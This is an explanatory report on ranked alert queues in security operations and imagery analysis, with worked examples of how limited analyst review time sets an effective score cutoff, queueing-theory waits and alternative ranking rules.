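# Ranked alert queues: how order and limited review time decide what analysts see

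## What a ranked alert queue is

A ranked alert queue is a list of items that software has flagged as possibly important, ordered by some measure of likelihood or urgency. Human analysts check it from the top down. Security operations centers, the teams that watch an organization's computer networks and review security alerts, often work from such lists. Military and intelligence analysts also use software to look for vehicles, ships or new construction in satellite and drone imagery. In both fields, the software tends to flag more than people have time to check. Analysts get as far down as their hours allow, and the remaining alerts go unread without anyone having decided to skip them.

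### From sensor to analyst

An invented case shows the steps. A satellite photographs a stretch of coast, and a detector, here a program trained to find mobile missile launchers, runs over the picture. It returns a match beside a tree line. That is a *detection*: a machine's report that a sensor record may contain something of interest. With the detection comes a *confidence score*, a number that expresses how strongly the spot matches what the team is looking for. Say the score is 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. (This need not be a probability. A score of 0.62 does not guarantee that 62 of every 100 such matches are launchers.)

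The system then compares the detection's score with the *set threshold*, a minimum score that someone chose in advance. Detections that score below it never reach a person. If the threshold is 0.50, our detection passes and becomes an *alert*, a detection queued for a human analyst to review. A ranking rule then determines the alert's position in the queue. The simplest rule sorts by confidence score, which on this day puts our alert, with its score of 0.62, at position 340 of 1,000.

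The analysts start at the top of the queue, open each alert, look at the image, and either confirm or dismiss the find. Their *review capacity*, the number of alerts the team can check in a given period, is 100 per shift. The hundredth alert has a score of 0.81, so 0.81 is the *effective cutoff*, the score of the last alert analysts reach before their time runs out. The possible launcher by the tree line scored above the threshold someone chose but below the effective cutoff, which nobody chose, so no analyst ever opens it.

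The steps vary between real systems. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, describes a military version in which computer-vision models label a potential target in live satellite or drone video, a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen, and a human analyst validates the label. In network security, the sensor record is usually a log entry or a piece of network traffic, and the detector is often a written rule with a severity level assigned by the rule's author.

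A single record may also mean little until software combines it with others. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a crashing PDF reader, a newly created user account and heavy outbound traffic. None of these justifies an analyst's time on its own, but all three on the same machine within a day might mean that malware has got in and is sending data out. Some security teams therefore add up the risk for each machine or user and have an analyst review it only when the total passes a threshold.

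A filter may also sit between the detector and the queue. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, distinguishes tuning the detector so that it produces fewer alerts from filtering out existing alerts that look harmless. Analysts can't tell which has happened, because in either case they see no alert. The survey, like most writing on network security, uses "alert" for everything the detectors emit, but here the word covers only what reaches the queue.

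### Precision and recall

Two measures describe how a shift went. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 alerts in the example are *true alerts*, meaning they correspond to what the team is looking for. The analysts open the top 100, which include 25 true alerts. They recognize 24 of these and dismiss one by mistake.

*Precision* is the share of reviewed alerts that are true, here 25 out of 100, or 25 percent. *Recall* is the share of all true alerts that reviewers reach and recognize, here 24 out of 40, or 60 percent. Of the 16 true alerts the team missed, 15 were below position 100 and never opened, and an analyst reviewed the other but mistook it for a false alarm.

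Precision is easier to measure than recall, because a team that investigates its alerts properly can estimate precision from its own records. To estimate recall, the team would also need to know how many true alerts were in the part of the queue that nobody read, and it ordinarily does not. Researchers can run simulated attacks, as Uetz and colleagues did for several of their datasets, so that they can label every alert as true or false, including those an analyst would not have reached.

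Recall in this sense also leaves out real objects that never entered the queue, because only items in the queue count as alerts. A real launcher with a score of 0.40 was never an alert, so a team could reach 100 percent recall and still know nothing about it.

In practice, true alerts can be far rarer than 40 in 1,000. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large security operations center where only about 0.01 percent of daily alerts, or one in 10,000, were linked to a real attack. At that rate, a reviewer who opens alerts at random will mostly open false ones for weeks, and even a good ranking may have low precision.

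### Three ways of going unseen

The launcher in the example went unseen because of its place in the queue. It could also have disappeared earlier or later.

If the alert had scored 0.40, it would have fallen below the threshold, and reordering the queue could not have helped. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) describes a ranking system that Microsoft sells as part of its security software, and states that the system cannot surface an attack that the detection software never reported. Any fix would have to be made in the detector or the threshold.

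An alert that enters the queue may wait there until the shift ends. Ndichu and colleagues measure this with the uninvestigated rate, which is the number of alerts nobody made a decision on divided by the number that arrived. In the example, it is 900 out of 1,000. Real rates are harder to determine. Freitas and colleagues cite earlier work in which large organizations saw up to 232 incidents a day (an incident is a bundle of related alerts) and never resolved 51 percent of them. Analysts may have started on some of these and left them, so the share never opened could be lower.

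Analysts also open some alerts and barely look at them. Ndichu and colleagues list "severity-based skimming" among the habits that analysts fall into during a long run of weak alerts, along with using blanket rules to suppress whole classes of alerts and relying too much on their tools' severity scores. An analyst who glances at a low-ranked alert and closes it has made a decision, so the log shows the alert as reviewed and the uninvestigated rate does not include it. If the alert was true, someone would have to check the case again to find the mistake. The survey proposes a separate measure for declining judgment, the drop in an analyst's accuracy between the start of a shift and a later hour, but the evidence it cites for such a drop consists of analysts' own impressions and practitioner reports.

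This report is about alerts that entered the queue but still went unseen, either because nobody reached them or because somebody gave them too little attention. A set threshold is a decision that people can look up, argue about and change, but nobody makes such a decision about an alert that goes unseen at position 340.

### Why there is never enough time

In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar Technologies, an American satellite company, told CSIS that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day's imagery from Maxar's satellites. Keeping up with that volume would have taken about 31,000 analysts (85 times 365) doing nothing else.

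CSIS doesn't show how the estimate was calculated, and Maxar sold both images and software for analyzing them, so it had some incentive to favor a large number. I would not rely on the figure of 85. But the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were ten times too high, because employing 3,000 full-time analysts for one company's satellites would still be impractical.

Collection has also grown since then. In December 2022 Maxar's chief executive, Dan Jablonsky, told a Senate subcommittee that a new group of satellites, not yet in service, would more than triple the company's capacity for its sharpest imagery (Jablonsky 2022, *Written Testimony of Dan Jablonsky*). In this "30 cm class", each pixel covers roughly 30 centimeters of ground. The first two satellites went up in May 2024 and the last two in February 2025. The company, now called Vantor, expected the full constellation to collect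 more than 6 million square kilometers a day (Vantor 2025, *Maxar Successfully Launches Fifth and Sixth WorldView Legion Satellites*). A year later it said that the new satellites had doubled its collection capacity (Vantor 2026). If viewing time rises in proportion to the area, 85 years of viewing becomes about 170.

These figures are for raw imagery, and a detector is meant to spare people from looking at all of it. In *Sensing the Threat*, Shelby Pierson argues for much wider use of computer vision and describes software that picks out and prioritizes sites so that analysts need not review every image. She is a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the American agency for imagery intelligence, and reports that analysts there and elsewhere in government still do much of the scanning by hand.

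A detector reduces the number of events analysts have to review, but may still leave too many. Uetz and colleagues collected one week of alerts from 44 servers at a company that hosts business software. Six detection rules in one of the company's security products produced 15,060 alerts, including those from an attack the researchers staged. Assuming five minutes per alert, reviewing them all would take 1,255 hours, or about a week of full-time work for thirty people.

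### Why teams rank at all

A team that can open only 100 of 1,000 alerts has to choose which 100. If it opens them in order of arrival, the first 100 will resemble a random sample, because arrival time usually has little to do with whether an alert is true. If 40 of the 1,000 alerts are true, that sample will contain about four of them. With the ranked queue in the example, the same team saw 25 true alerts in the same shift.

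The argument for ranking depends on the score being useful. Uetz and colleagues tested a score on eight sets of security alerts. It combines five simple clues, including the severity level of the rule, the number of alerts on the same machine within a minute, and the number of different kinds of alert within an hour. To avoid tailoring the score to the test, they set the weights for each dataset using results from the other seven. They then examined what a team would find if it could read only the top tenth of the queue. The table gives their results for the two datasets with the smallest share of true alerts. The last column is calculated by dividing the number of true alerts by ten.

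| Dataset | Alerts in the queue | True alerts | Found with the combined score | Found by severity level | Expected in random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIT-ADS Suricata | 9,186 | 44 | 43 | 28.6 | 4.4 |
| DEDALE Sigma | 1,819 | 51 | 50 | 7.7 | 5.1 |

The fractions under severity level are averages. On the second dataset, sorting by severity was hardly better than not sorting.

A bad score can rank alerts worse than a random order would. Uetz and colleagues measure rankings by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect order scores 1, a random order 0.5, and an exactly backwards order 0. Over the eight datasets, the combined score averaged 0.92 and severity level averaged 0.72. Ranking by rarity, on the plausible theory that attacks look unusual, averaged between 0.31 and 0.48 depending on the time window. On one dataset it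 scored 0.00 for the two shorter windows, apparently because the attack set off floods of similar alerts and the rare ones were harmless. A team that ranked by rarity there would have read nearly every false alert before the first true one.

I would treat 43 out of 44 as a best case. Both datasets in the table come from test networks with simulated users, whose behavior is more regular than real staff's. Only one of the eight datasets contains ordinary activity from a working company, although the combined score also did very well on that one. The study also assumes that every alert takes the same time to check, which its authors concede may be an oversimplification. If true alerts take longer, as I would expect, analysts work more slowly through a queue with many of them at the top, so the gain per hour is smaller than the gain per alert.

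Freitas and colleagues compared ranking with order of arrival on live queues from 1,000 organizations. Security experts went through each full queue, without seeing any system's ranking, and picked the incidents that deserved attention first. The researchers measured what share of those incidents each method placed in its top ten. The share was 9.5 percent for random order, 13.7 percent for ordering by time, 52.1 percent for ordering by severity, and 92.8 percent for Microsoft's ranking.

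The developers evaluated their own product, and much of its lead over simpler formulas comes from adjustments that security researchers made by hand, so the system's rankings and the experts' judgments may reflect some of the same opinions. The experts also judged how urgent each incident was, not whether it was real, and a real incident can be too minor to come first. Even so, order of arrival did little better than chance on the live queues and worse than chance (7.7 percent against 10.9) on a public set of 499 older queues.

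Analysts can read further down a ranked list on quiet days than on busy ones, so the team doesn't have to guess the right threshold. The alternative is to raise the threshold until the staff can handle the number of alerts, but Uetz and colleagues object that a fixed threshold will usually let through either too many or too few.

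## How limited review time turns a score into a cutoff

Three things determine the effective cutoff: how many alerts the analysts can review, how many are in the queue, and how the scores are spread. Review capacity, written K, comes from a simple division:

K = analyst minutes ÷ minutes per alert

Analysts who work strictly from the top read the K highest-scoring alerts. The effective cutoff is therefore the score that K alerts exceed. For a queue of N alerts, it is the score c at which

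N × (share of alerts scoring above c) = K

If K is larger than N, the analysts finish the queue and only the set threshold limits what they see. If K is smaller, a set threshold below c doesn't change what they read, because it only removes alerts they would never have reached.

### One shift worked through

For example, a team of four analysts with six hours each for reviewing alerts has 1,440 minutes in total. At 3 minutes per alert, the team can review 480 alerts, so K is 480. Its queue holds 2,000 alerts, of which 100 are true. The team has set no threshold, so every detection becomes an alert.

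The cutoff also depends on how the scores are spread, which we have to make up for this example. Suppose false alerts are equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 1, so the share of them above a score t is 1 − t. True alerts tend to score higher, and the share of them above t is 1 − t². Half of the false alerts and three quarters of the true ones then score above 0.5. This gives an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.5 for a random order. It is slightly below the average of 0.72 for severity level on the datasets of Uetz and colleagues.

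The cutoff c is the solution of

1,900 × (1 − c) + 100 × (1 − c²) = 480

which is about 0.77. Above it lie 439 false alerts and 41 true ones. A team reading in random order would have reached 24 true alerts, so the ranking helps, but 59 true alerts still go unread.

If a manager now sets a threshold of 0.50 to relieve the team, the queue shrinks to 1,025 alerts, but the analysts still read the same 480. The uninvestigated rate nevertheless drops from 76 to 53 percent. Recall rises from 41 to 55 percent (assuming the analysts recognize every true alert they open) because 25 true alerts fall below the threshold and are no longer counted. Only a threshold above 0.77 changes what anyone reads. A threshold of 0.90 would leave 209 alerts, only 19 of them true, and reading them would take about ten and a half of the team's 24 available hours.

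The alerts just below the cutoff aren't much less likely to be true than those the team reads. Around a score of 0.77, about 7.5 percent of alerts are true, compared with 9.5 percent at the top of the queue. Reaching one more true alert would take an analyst about 40 minutes, and a fifth analyst would reach about nine more true alerts per shift. Whether that is worth a salary depends on what a missed alert costs, which the score does not measure.

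The table shows how the cutoff moves when conditions change. The 15-minute row uses an example of an analyst's time budget per alert from *After the Breach* (Rao, 2024), a survey of software for investigating attacks.

| Conditions | Reviews | Effective cutoff | True alerts reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 480 | 0.77 | 41 of 100 |
| Twice as many true and false alerts | 480 | 0.89 | 43 of 200 |
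| 2,000 extra alerts, all false | 480 | 0.88 | 22 of 100 |
| 4.5 minutes per alert | 320 | 0.85 | 28 of 100 |
| 15 minutes per alert | 96 | 0.95 | 9 of 100 |

On the day with twice as many alerts, the team reaches 43 true ones instead of 41. The shift would look normal or slightly better in its records, but the team misses 157 true alerts instead of 59. Analysts would read an alert with a score of 0.80 on the ordinary day but not the same alert on the busy day, even though no rule has changed.

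The flood of false alerts does more damage. A badly written detection rule could cause one, as could an attacker who deliberately sets off harmless alerts. The number of real threats and their scores stay the same, but the team now reaches about half as many of them as before.

An average of 4.5 minutes per alert can come from slow analysts, but also from true alerts that take longer to review. If a false alert still takes 3 minutes but a true one takes 20 because the analyst has to follow it up, the average over the shift is almost exactly 4.5. A day with more real events therefore has a higher cutoff, even if the total number of alerts stays the same.

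These figures are averages over many imaginary shifts, and they assume that analysts follow the ranking exactly. Different score distributions would give different numbers, but each change would be in the same direction for any score that is better than chance.

### Reading faster instead

A team that is falling behind can also spend less time on each alert. At 1.5 minutes per alert, our four analysts open 960 alerts, the cutoff falls to 0.53, and they reach about 72 true alerts instead of 41. They will presumably also make more mistakes. If they recognize every true alert they open when working carefully, they have to recognize more than 57 percent (41 divided by 72) when hurrying to find more in total. If they recognize only 90 percent when working carefully, the break-even rate falls to 51 percent.

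The better the ranking, the more accurate hurried review must be to find as many true alerts as careful review. In a randomly ordered queue, analysts who reviewed twice as many alerts would reach twice as many true ones, so hurried review would need to be only half as accurate as careful review. If the score placed all 100 true alerts among the first 480, analysts would find no more by reading further, and any accuracy they lost by hurrying would mean fewer true alerts found.

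How much accuracy does an analyst lose by halving the time? Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, offer a way to think about it, in a mathematical model of workplaces where people check drafts written by AI. In their model, the chance that a reviewer misses an error falls with review time r as

p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) × e^(−κr)

Here p₀ is the chance of a miss with no review, p∞ is the chance that remains however long the reviewer looks, and κ (kappa) is the reviewer's skill. Each extra minute helps less than the one before.

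If this curve applies to alerts, a team finds more true alerts by hurrying. This example assumes that an analyst recognizes no true alerts in zero time and all of them in unlimited time. If three minutes are enough to recognize 90 percent of true alerts, then 1.5 minutes are enough for 68 percent. The hurried team would find 49 true alerts and the careful team 37.

But the curve leaves out any time spent before useful work begins. If the analyst needs the first minute to open the record and find the right part of the image, careful review has two useful minutes and hurried review has half a minute. With recognition at three minutes still 90 percent, recognition at 1.5 minutes falls to 44 percent. The hurried team then finds only 31, fewer than the careful team, which reverses the earlier result.

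Bartolucci and Vivo assume their curve rather than measure it, and checking a draft differs from judging a satellite image or a log entry. A team could measure its own curve by placing known true alerts in the queue and comparing how many its analysts recognize at each speed. Without such a test, the team has little basis for choosing between reviewing alerts faster and raising the cutoff.

The two choices also lead to different kinds of misses. In the break-even case, both teams recognize 41 true alerts. The careful team leaves the other 59 unread, while the hurried team leaves 28 unread and closes 31 as false alarms. An unread alert stays in the queue, where someone may find it on a quiet day, but a colleague who comes across a closed alert has a reason to skip it, because an analyst has already judged it false.

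Misses may also create more work. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, some errors that escape review return to the same team as repairs, which take up hours it needed for reviewing. For a security team, the equivalent would be an intrusion missed in March that takes up half of April. An unopened alert can lead to this as easily as a misjudged one, so both responses can create this extra work.

In practice a team may well both check fewer items and spend less time on each. When the queue in Bartolucci and Vivo's model gets crowded, it is rational for reviewers to check only the riskier drafts and to spend less time on those, because each minute of checking delays more drafts when more are waiting. The model is theoretical, and it differs from an alert queue in that an unchecked draft goes out to a customer, whereas an unread alert stays in the queue. Still, it gives a reason to expect even conscientious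 analysts to skim at busy times.

### When alerts keep arriving

The calculation so far covered one shift, with all the alerts waiting at the start. Now suppose the team carries its 1,520 unread alerts, all scoring below 0.77, over to the next day, when another 2,000 of the same kind arrive. The new batch contains 480 alerts above 0.77, which fill the whole shift, so the leftovers go unread again. The backlog grows by 1,520 every day until fewer alerts arrive.

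In a live queue, alerts arrive throughout the day, and how long each one waits matters as well as whether anyone reads it. The standard formula for that wait comes from Cobham (1954). *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems* uses the example of a crowded communication channel on which urgent messages go ahead of routine ones. Kesten and Runnenburg later derived the same formula by another method in *Priority in waiting line problems*.

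They assume that alerts arrive at random and belong to priority classes. When the reviewer is free, the reviewer takes the oldest alert in the highest class that has any waiting and reviews it without interruption.

In this example, the team can review 20 alerts an hour, or one every 3 minutes on average. Each hour brings 6 high-priority alerts, 10 medium and 20 low. The *load* of a priority class is the share of the team's capacity needed to review all its alerts, so the loads are 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0. To keep the arithmetic short, we treat the team as one reviewer whose review times follow an exponential distribution, so most reviews are short and a few are long.

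A high-priority alert first has to wait for the review in progress to end, which takes 3 minutes on average. This is longer than half of a typical review (1.5 minutes) because long reviews fill more of the day, so a new alert is more likely to arrive during one. The alert also waits for any earlier high-priority alerts, which adds about 1.3 minutes and brings its mean wait to 4.3 minutes.

A medium alert waits longer, about 21 minutes in total. That includes 3 minutes for the review in progress, 1.3 minutes for high-priority alerts already in the queue, and 10.7 minutes for earlier medium alerts. High-priority alerts that arrive during the wait go ahead of it and add another 6.4 minutes.

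The general formula gives the same results:

Mean wait = W₀ ÷ [(1 − load of all higher classes) × (1 − load of all higher classes and this one)]

W₀ is the mean time until the current review ends. The formula gives 3 ÷ (1 × 0.7), or 4.3 minutes, for high-priority alerts and 3 ÷ (0.7 × 0.2), or 21.4 minutes, for medium-priority alerts.

The formula fails for low-priority alerts. The three loads add up to 1.8, which makes the last factor negative and would give a negative waiting time. High and medium alerts take 16 of the 20 reviews in an hour, which leaves 4 for the 20 low alerts that arrive. The backlog therefore grows by 16 alerts an hour, and the average wait never stabilizes. If analysts take the oldest first, a low alert that arrives three hours after the queue opens has about 48 unread low alerts ahead of it and gets its review around hour 15. Later arrivals wait even longer. This is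 called *starvation*, which means that a low-priority item waits without limit because higher-priority items keep arriving.

Cobham's original article wrongly stated that the formula also held for a permanently overloaded system. John Danskin pointed out the error, and Cobham (1955) acknowledged it in *Letter to the Editor—Priority Assignment—A Correction*. It is easy to repeat the mistake by calculating W₀ from all 36 alerts that arrive in an hour, which gives waits of 7.7 and 38.6 minutes for the two upper classes. W₀ should include only the 20 reviews that take place, because a low alert that nobody opens can't delay other alerts.

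Kesten and Runnenburg state the rule for overload without proving it. The rule uses a running total of the classes' loads, added from the highest class downward. Classes have finite waits as long as the total stays below 1. The class at which it reaches 1 gets whatever review time is left over, and its mean wait is infinite. Any classes below that get no review time in the long run. If our team added an "informational" class beneath the low one, analysts would in effect never open its alerts.

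The cutoff is thus the point where cumulative load reaches capacity, as in the single shift, but with arrivals per hour in place of alerts in the queue and reviews per hour in place of K. It doesn't depend on whether review times vary. If every review took exactly 3 minutes, the waits for high and medium alerts would be half as long, but analysts would still have time for only 4 low alerts an hour.

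In a live queue, the cutoff is gradual. Suppose analysts rank alerts by a finely graded score instead of three classes, and the queue is still overloaded. An alert then waits about 12 minutes if higher-scoring alerts take up half of capacity, 75 minutes if they take up 80 percent, and five hours if they take up 90 percent. All three alerts are above the cutoff, and analysts would eventually open each of them. But after five hours, a mobile launcher might have left or the shift might have ended. An alert can therefore clear the effective cutoff and still go unseen, or be seen too late to help.

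Radiologists face a similar problem when software moves suspicious scans to the front of their queue. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared more than 87 such devices, most of them built to look for a single condition. In *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues at the agency (2025) used priority-queue theory to compare reading scans in order of arrival with reading flagged scans first. In their brain-imaging scenarios, flagged patients waited much less, but patients with a different urgent condition could wait substantially longer. For example, if a device flags only one kind of stroke, a patient with another kind waits behind every flagged scan, including the false alarms.

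They also compared radiologists who finish their current scan with radiologists who interrupt it when a flagged one arrives. In our alert queue, interrupting the current review would cut the mean wait for high-priority alerts from 4.3 minutes to about 1.3, if analysts could resume that review without losing time. It wouldn't add capacity, so low-priority alerts would still get 4 reviews an hour.

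The radiology results come from theory and simulation with a single radiologist, and they concern a department that eventually reads every scan, so a low place in the queue only delays the reading. When more alerts arrive than analysts have time to review, they may never look at the ones ranked low.

### Choosing the cutoff from a review budget

A team that knows how many alerts it can review can calculate where the cutoff will fall and set its threshold there. *Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that sets its threshold this way. The researchers built it with the file-storage company Dropbox to detect *lateral movement*, in which an intruder who has taken over one machine uses it to log in to others on the same network.

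Hopper links individual logins into paths and looks for two signs of an intruder: a switch to someone else's credentials, and access to a machine that the original user has not used before. When the logs show the switch clearly, a fixed rule decides whether to raise an alert. If several people could have made the login, Hopper instead scores the path by how rarely its logins occur. The review budget applies to these unclear cases.

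The team enters B, the number of alerts of this kind that analysts have time to investigate on an average day, and Hopper sets the score cutoff from it. Hopper raises an alert if a new path's score would put it among the 30 × B most suspicious paths of the past 30 days. If B is 5, the cutoff is the score of the 150th most suspicious path in that period. This is, in effect, the point where analysts would have run out of time if they had investigated those paths in order, starting with the most suspicious.

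The researchers tested Hopper on 13 months of Dropbox logins with 327 staged attacks. Security staff carried out one as an exercise, and the researchers simulated the rest because Dropbox had never found a real case. With a budget of 5 alerts a day, Hopper caught 171 of the 180 attacks left to its scoring method. With a budget of 11, it caught all 180. A manager can then decide whether catching the last nine attacks is worth reviewing six more alerts a day, which would take about an hour and a half at Rao's 15 minutes per alert.

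"Caught" here means only that Hopper raised an alert. The study did not test whether a busy analyst would have recognized the attack.

The budget of 5 false alerts a day also applied only to the scoring method, which produced about 3.4, partly because weekends and holidays were quiet. The fixed rules, which had no budget, added 5.6. Reviewing the total of about nine a day would take 135 minutes at 15 minutes each, but the team might have set aside only 75. If it had no more time than that, analysts would stop about halfway through the alerts, and running out of time would again set a cutoff, higher than the one the team had chosen.

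A threshold based on a whole month can also give different results from a queue that analysts work through day by day. The attack that Dropbox's own staff carried out was the most suspicious path on its day but only the 45th most suspicious of its month. Analysts working from the top of that day's list would have opened it first, even if they ran out of time soon after. But a budget of one alert a day admits only about the top 30 paths of a month, so Hopper would probably have raised no alert for the attack.

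A weakness of daily rankings is that an intruder's chance of going unnoticed depends partly on what everyone else on the network is doing. More than 66 percent of the unclear attacks ranked first on their day, but the rest ranked below at least one other path. The attacks that Hopper missed had followed well-used routes on days when other unclear paths looked rarer.

The example shift illustrates Uetz and colleagues' objection to fixed thresholds. Suppose the team sets a threshold of 0.77, which on an ordinary day passes exactly the 480 alerts the analysts can read. On a day with twice the volume, 960 alerts pass but the analysts still read only 480, so the effective cutoff is 0.89, the same as without a threshold. On a day with half the volume, only 240 alerts pass, so the team is idle for half the shift and finds 20 of the day's 50 true alerts. Without a threshold, it would have read down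 to a score of 0.53 and found 36.

A chosen cutoff can move, though. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) proposes such a rule for content moderation, where AI makes a first judgment on each post and human reviewers check some of them. A post goes to the reviewers only if the expected harm from relying on the AI outweighs the congestion another review would add. Like an effective cutoff, this threshold rises as the queue fills and falls as it empties, but someone has explicitly defined the trade-off between harm and congestion. Posts that don't reach a reviewer still get a decision from the AI, whereas an alert left at the bottom of an ordinary queue gets none.

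Organizations also choose their review capacity. Facebook forecasts how many reviewers it will need, and *QUEST* (2021) describes the company's simulation of its moderation queues, which treats reviewers like call-center agents and flagged posts like incoming calls. In *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024), a theoretical study, the number of reviewers hired depends on how strictly the AI filters. A manager who uses such a model has to consider the threshold and staffing together. In many organizations, one person sets the threshold and another sets staffing, and the effective cutoff results from both decisions.

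Some proposals fix the hours instead. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes institutions that cap the total time their examiners spend on review, for instance at 100 hours a week. Submitters who stay within their allowance go straight into the queue, and others must take on an extra burden to enter. Reviewers take submissions in order of entry rather than by rank, but the study's backlog formula also applies to ranked queues. The backlog at the end of a period equals the previous period's backlog plus the new work, minus the cap, or zero if the result is negative. Our live queue receives 108 minutes of work an hour and has 60 minutes of review time, so its backlog grows by 48 minutes every hour. If the cap stays where it is, only fewer arrivals or shorter reviews can stop that growth.

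A team needs to know its K to use any of these methods, and also to choose a ranking. Ndichu and colleagues recommend judging a ranking by its first K positions, with K matched to the number of alerts that analysts can handle in a day. A method that sorts the top 1,000 alerts very accurately may be no better than another method for a team that reads only 96.

An accidental cutoff sends analysts the same alerts as a chosen one at the same score, but the team knows less about what it is missing. A team with a review budget can compare what it would catch by reviewing 11 alerts a day instead of 5, as Ho and colleagues did. A team without a budget can at least record the score of the last alert it opens each shift. After a few weeks, it would know how much its cutoff moves between quiet and busy days, and which alerts it has in effect decided not to read.

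## What the queue is ordered by

A team has time to review only some of its alerts, so the ranking rule determines which ones it reads. Most of the examples so far put the alerts with the highest confidence scores first. The theory behind that order comes from research on document search, where people also have more results than they have time to read.

### Ordering by probability

According to the *probability ranking principle*, a search system serves its user best when it lists documents from most to least likely to be relevant, with those probabilities estimated as well as the data allow. In *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR* (information retrieval), Robertson (1977) worked out when this is true. He credited the idea to W. S. Cooper, who had also questioned it. According to the textbook chapter *Probabilistic Retrieval*, Maron had claimed as early as 1964 that this order was optimal.

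Suppose an analyst has time to read two alerts from a queue of three, whose probabilities of being true are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. Reading the first two finds 1.5 true alerts on average, while reading the first and third finds 1.4. Replacing a likelier alert with a less likely one lowers the average, so an analyst who can read only some of the queue will find the most true alerts on average if it is ordered from most to least likely.

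The same reasoning works for two reviews or 480, so a team can rank its alerts without knowing how far down it will get.

Costs that are the same for every alert don't change the order either. In *The PRP with retrieval costs* (2008), a page from an online textbook, C₁ is the cost of missing a relevant item and C₀ the cost of retrieving an irrelevant one. The next item in the list is the one with the lowest value of

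C₀ × (1 − p) − C₁ × p

where p is the probability of relevance. This equals C₀ − (C₀ + C₁) × p, so the lowest value always belongs to the highest p. The costs only determine where reading stops being worthwhile, at p = C₀ ÷ (C₀ + C₁). If missing a true alert costs 19 times as much as opening a false one, reading pays down to a probability of 5 percent. In the example shift with four analysts, that point lies at a score of 0.50, or 1,025 alerts deep, and the team had time for 480.

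The argument assumes that all true alerts are worth the same, that every review takes equally long, and that the value of one alert doesn't depend on the others. Robertson found that the principle fails when its assumptions are false, and that the main difficulty is that it considers each document independently of the rest. The principle also needs accurate probabilities, which *Probabilistic Retrieval* calls "an extremely troublesome assumption". Each of these assumptions is often false in an alert queue.

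### Value per review minute

Let an alert be true with probability p, worth v if true, and take t minutes to review. One review then yields p × v on average, and each minute of it yields p × v ÷ t. Moving a minute from an alert with a low yield to one with a high yield raises the total, so the best order is by

priority = probability × value ÷ review minutes

Probability order is the special case in which v and t are the same for every alert. The table compares two invented types of alert.

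| Type | Probability true | Value if true | Minutes | Reviews per hour | True alerts per hour | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 1 | 10 | 6 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Y | 0.3 | 5 | 5 | 12 | 3.6 | 18 |

Sorting the queue by confidence puts every X alert ahead of the first Y. If there are enough X alerts to fill the shift, analysts never open a Y, even though an hour spent on Y alerts is worth more than three times as much as an hour on X. If the team switched to Y, its precision would fall from 90 to 30 percent and it would find fewer true alerts per hour, so a manager who watched only those two measures would think the change had failed.

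The values are somebody's judgment, and the order now depends on the size of each probability. Confidence order depends only on which scores are higher, but once values are included, an error in the size of a score can change the order even if the scores are ranked correctly. The example has a large margin for error, because Y stays ahead as long as more than 9 percent of Y alerts are true.

Facebook has used a measure of this kind. *QUEST* defines the "review value" of a flagged post as the harm a review would prevent relative to the effort it takes, and suggests estimating it from predicted views, severity and review time. *QUEST* also notes that nobody knows the severity for certain until after the review, a difficulty that applies to any alert.

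The value of finding an error also depends on whether anyone can act on it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested this with 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them wrong. Reviewers could check 144. Nearly all the answers they checked were wrong, whether the queue was ranked by risk of error alone or by risk × repairability × impact. But the available evidence was enough to correct about 43 of those errors under the first ranking and about 102 under the second.

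The result comes from a constructed test without human reviewers. The researchers assigned repairability by type of error, and the type also largely determined which errors counted as repaired, so the setup made a gain likely. In the main runs they gave every answer the same review time, so the division by minutes is mostly untested. In one run, the new order reached 56 of the 60 wrong figures but none of the 60 answers that overstated the scope of the evidence, even though the researchers had rated those twice as serious.

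As Park and colleagues note, sorting alerts by value per minute of review time only approximates the best order when analysts have to finish what they open. With an hour left in the shift, this sort puts a 10-minute alert worth 2 ahead of a 60-minute alert worth 9, which then no longer fits. The loss occurs only at the end of the shift, so it matters little when reviews take minutes.

### Several alerts for one event

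Overlapping images can show the same parked truck ten times and produce ten alerts. Suppose these alerts all score 0.8 and are either all true or all false. Ten other alerts, for ten unrelated objects, score 0.4. An analyst has time for ten reviews.

If the queue is ordered by probability, all ten alerts the analyst opens are about the truck. On average 8 of them are true, but they reveal at most one real object, and there is a 20 percent chance of finding nothing. If the analyst instead opens one truck alert and nine of the others, the average falls to 4.4 true alerts, but each is a separate object, and the chance of finding nothing drops to 0.2 percent. Precision per alert is still higher with the first order, at 80 percent compared with 44 percent.

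Chen and Karger (2006), in *Less is More*, found the same weakness in document search. If a system's model of what the user wants is wrong, the same error recurs down the whole list. For users who need at least one good result, finding the best set is computationally intractable, so they propose a shortcut that fills each position with the document most likely to be relevant, assuming that everything above it is irrelevant. On standard test searches, this order produced at least one relevant document more often than probability order did. It also gave more varied results for ambiguous searches such as "Trojan horse", without explicit instructions to vary them.

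In the truck example, the shortcut moves on after one alert because the other nine are false if the first is false and add nothing if it is true. Real duplicates are rarely so exact. A second image from a better angle may settle a doubtful case, so it still has some value.

Related alerts can also be more valuable together, as with the crashing PDF reader, the new account and the outbound traffic that Uetz and colleagues describe. Grouping alerts by event before ranking them helps in both cases, provided the grouping is correct. If software wrongly adds a real launcher's alert to a group that an analyst has already dismissed, that alert may go unread no matter how high its own score is.

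### Alerts that lose value while they wait

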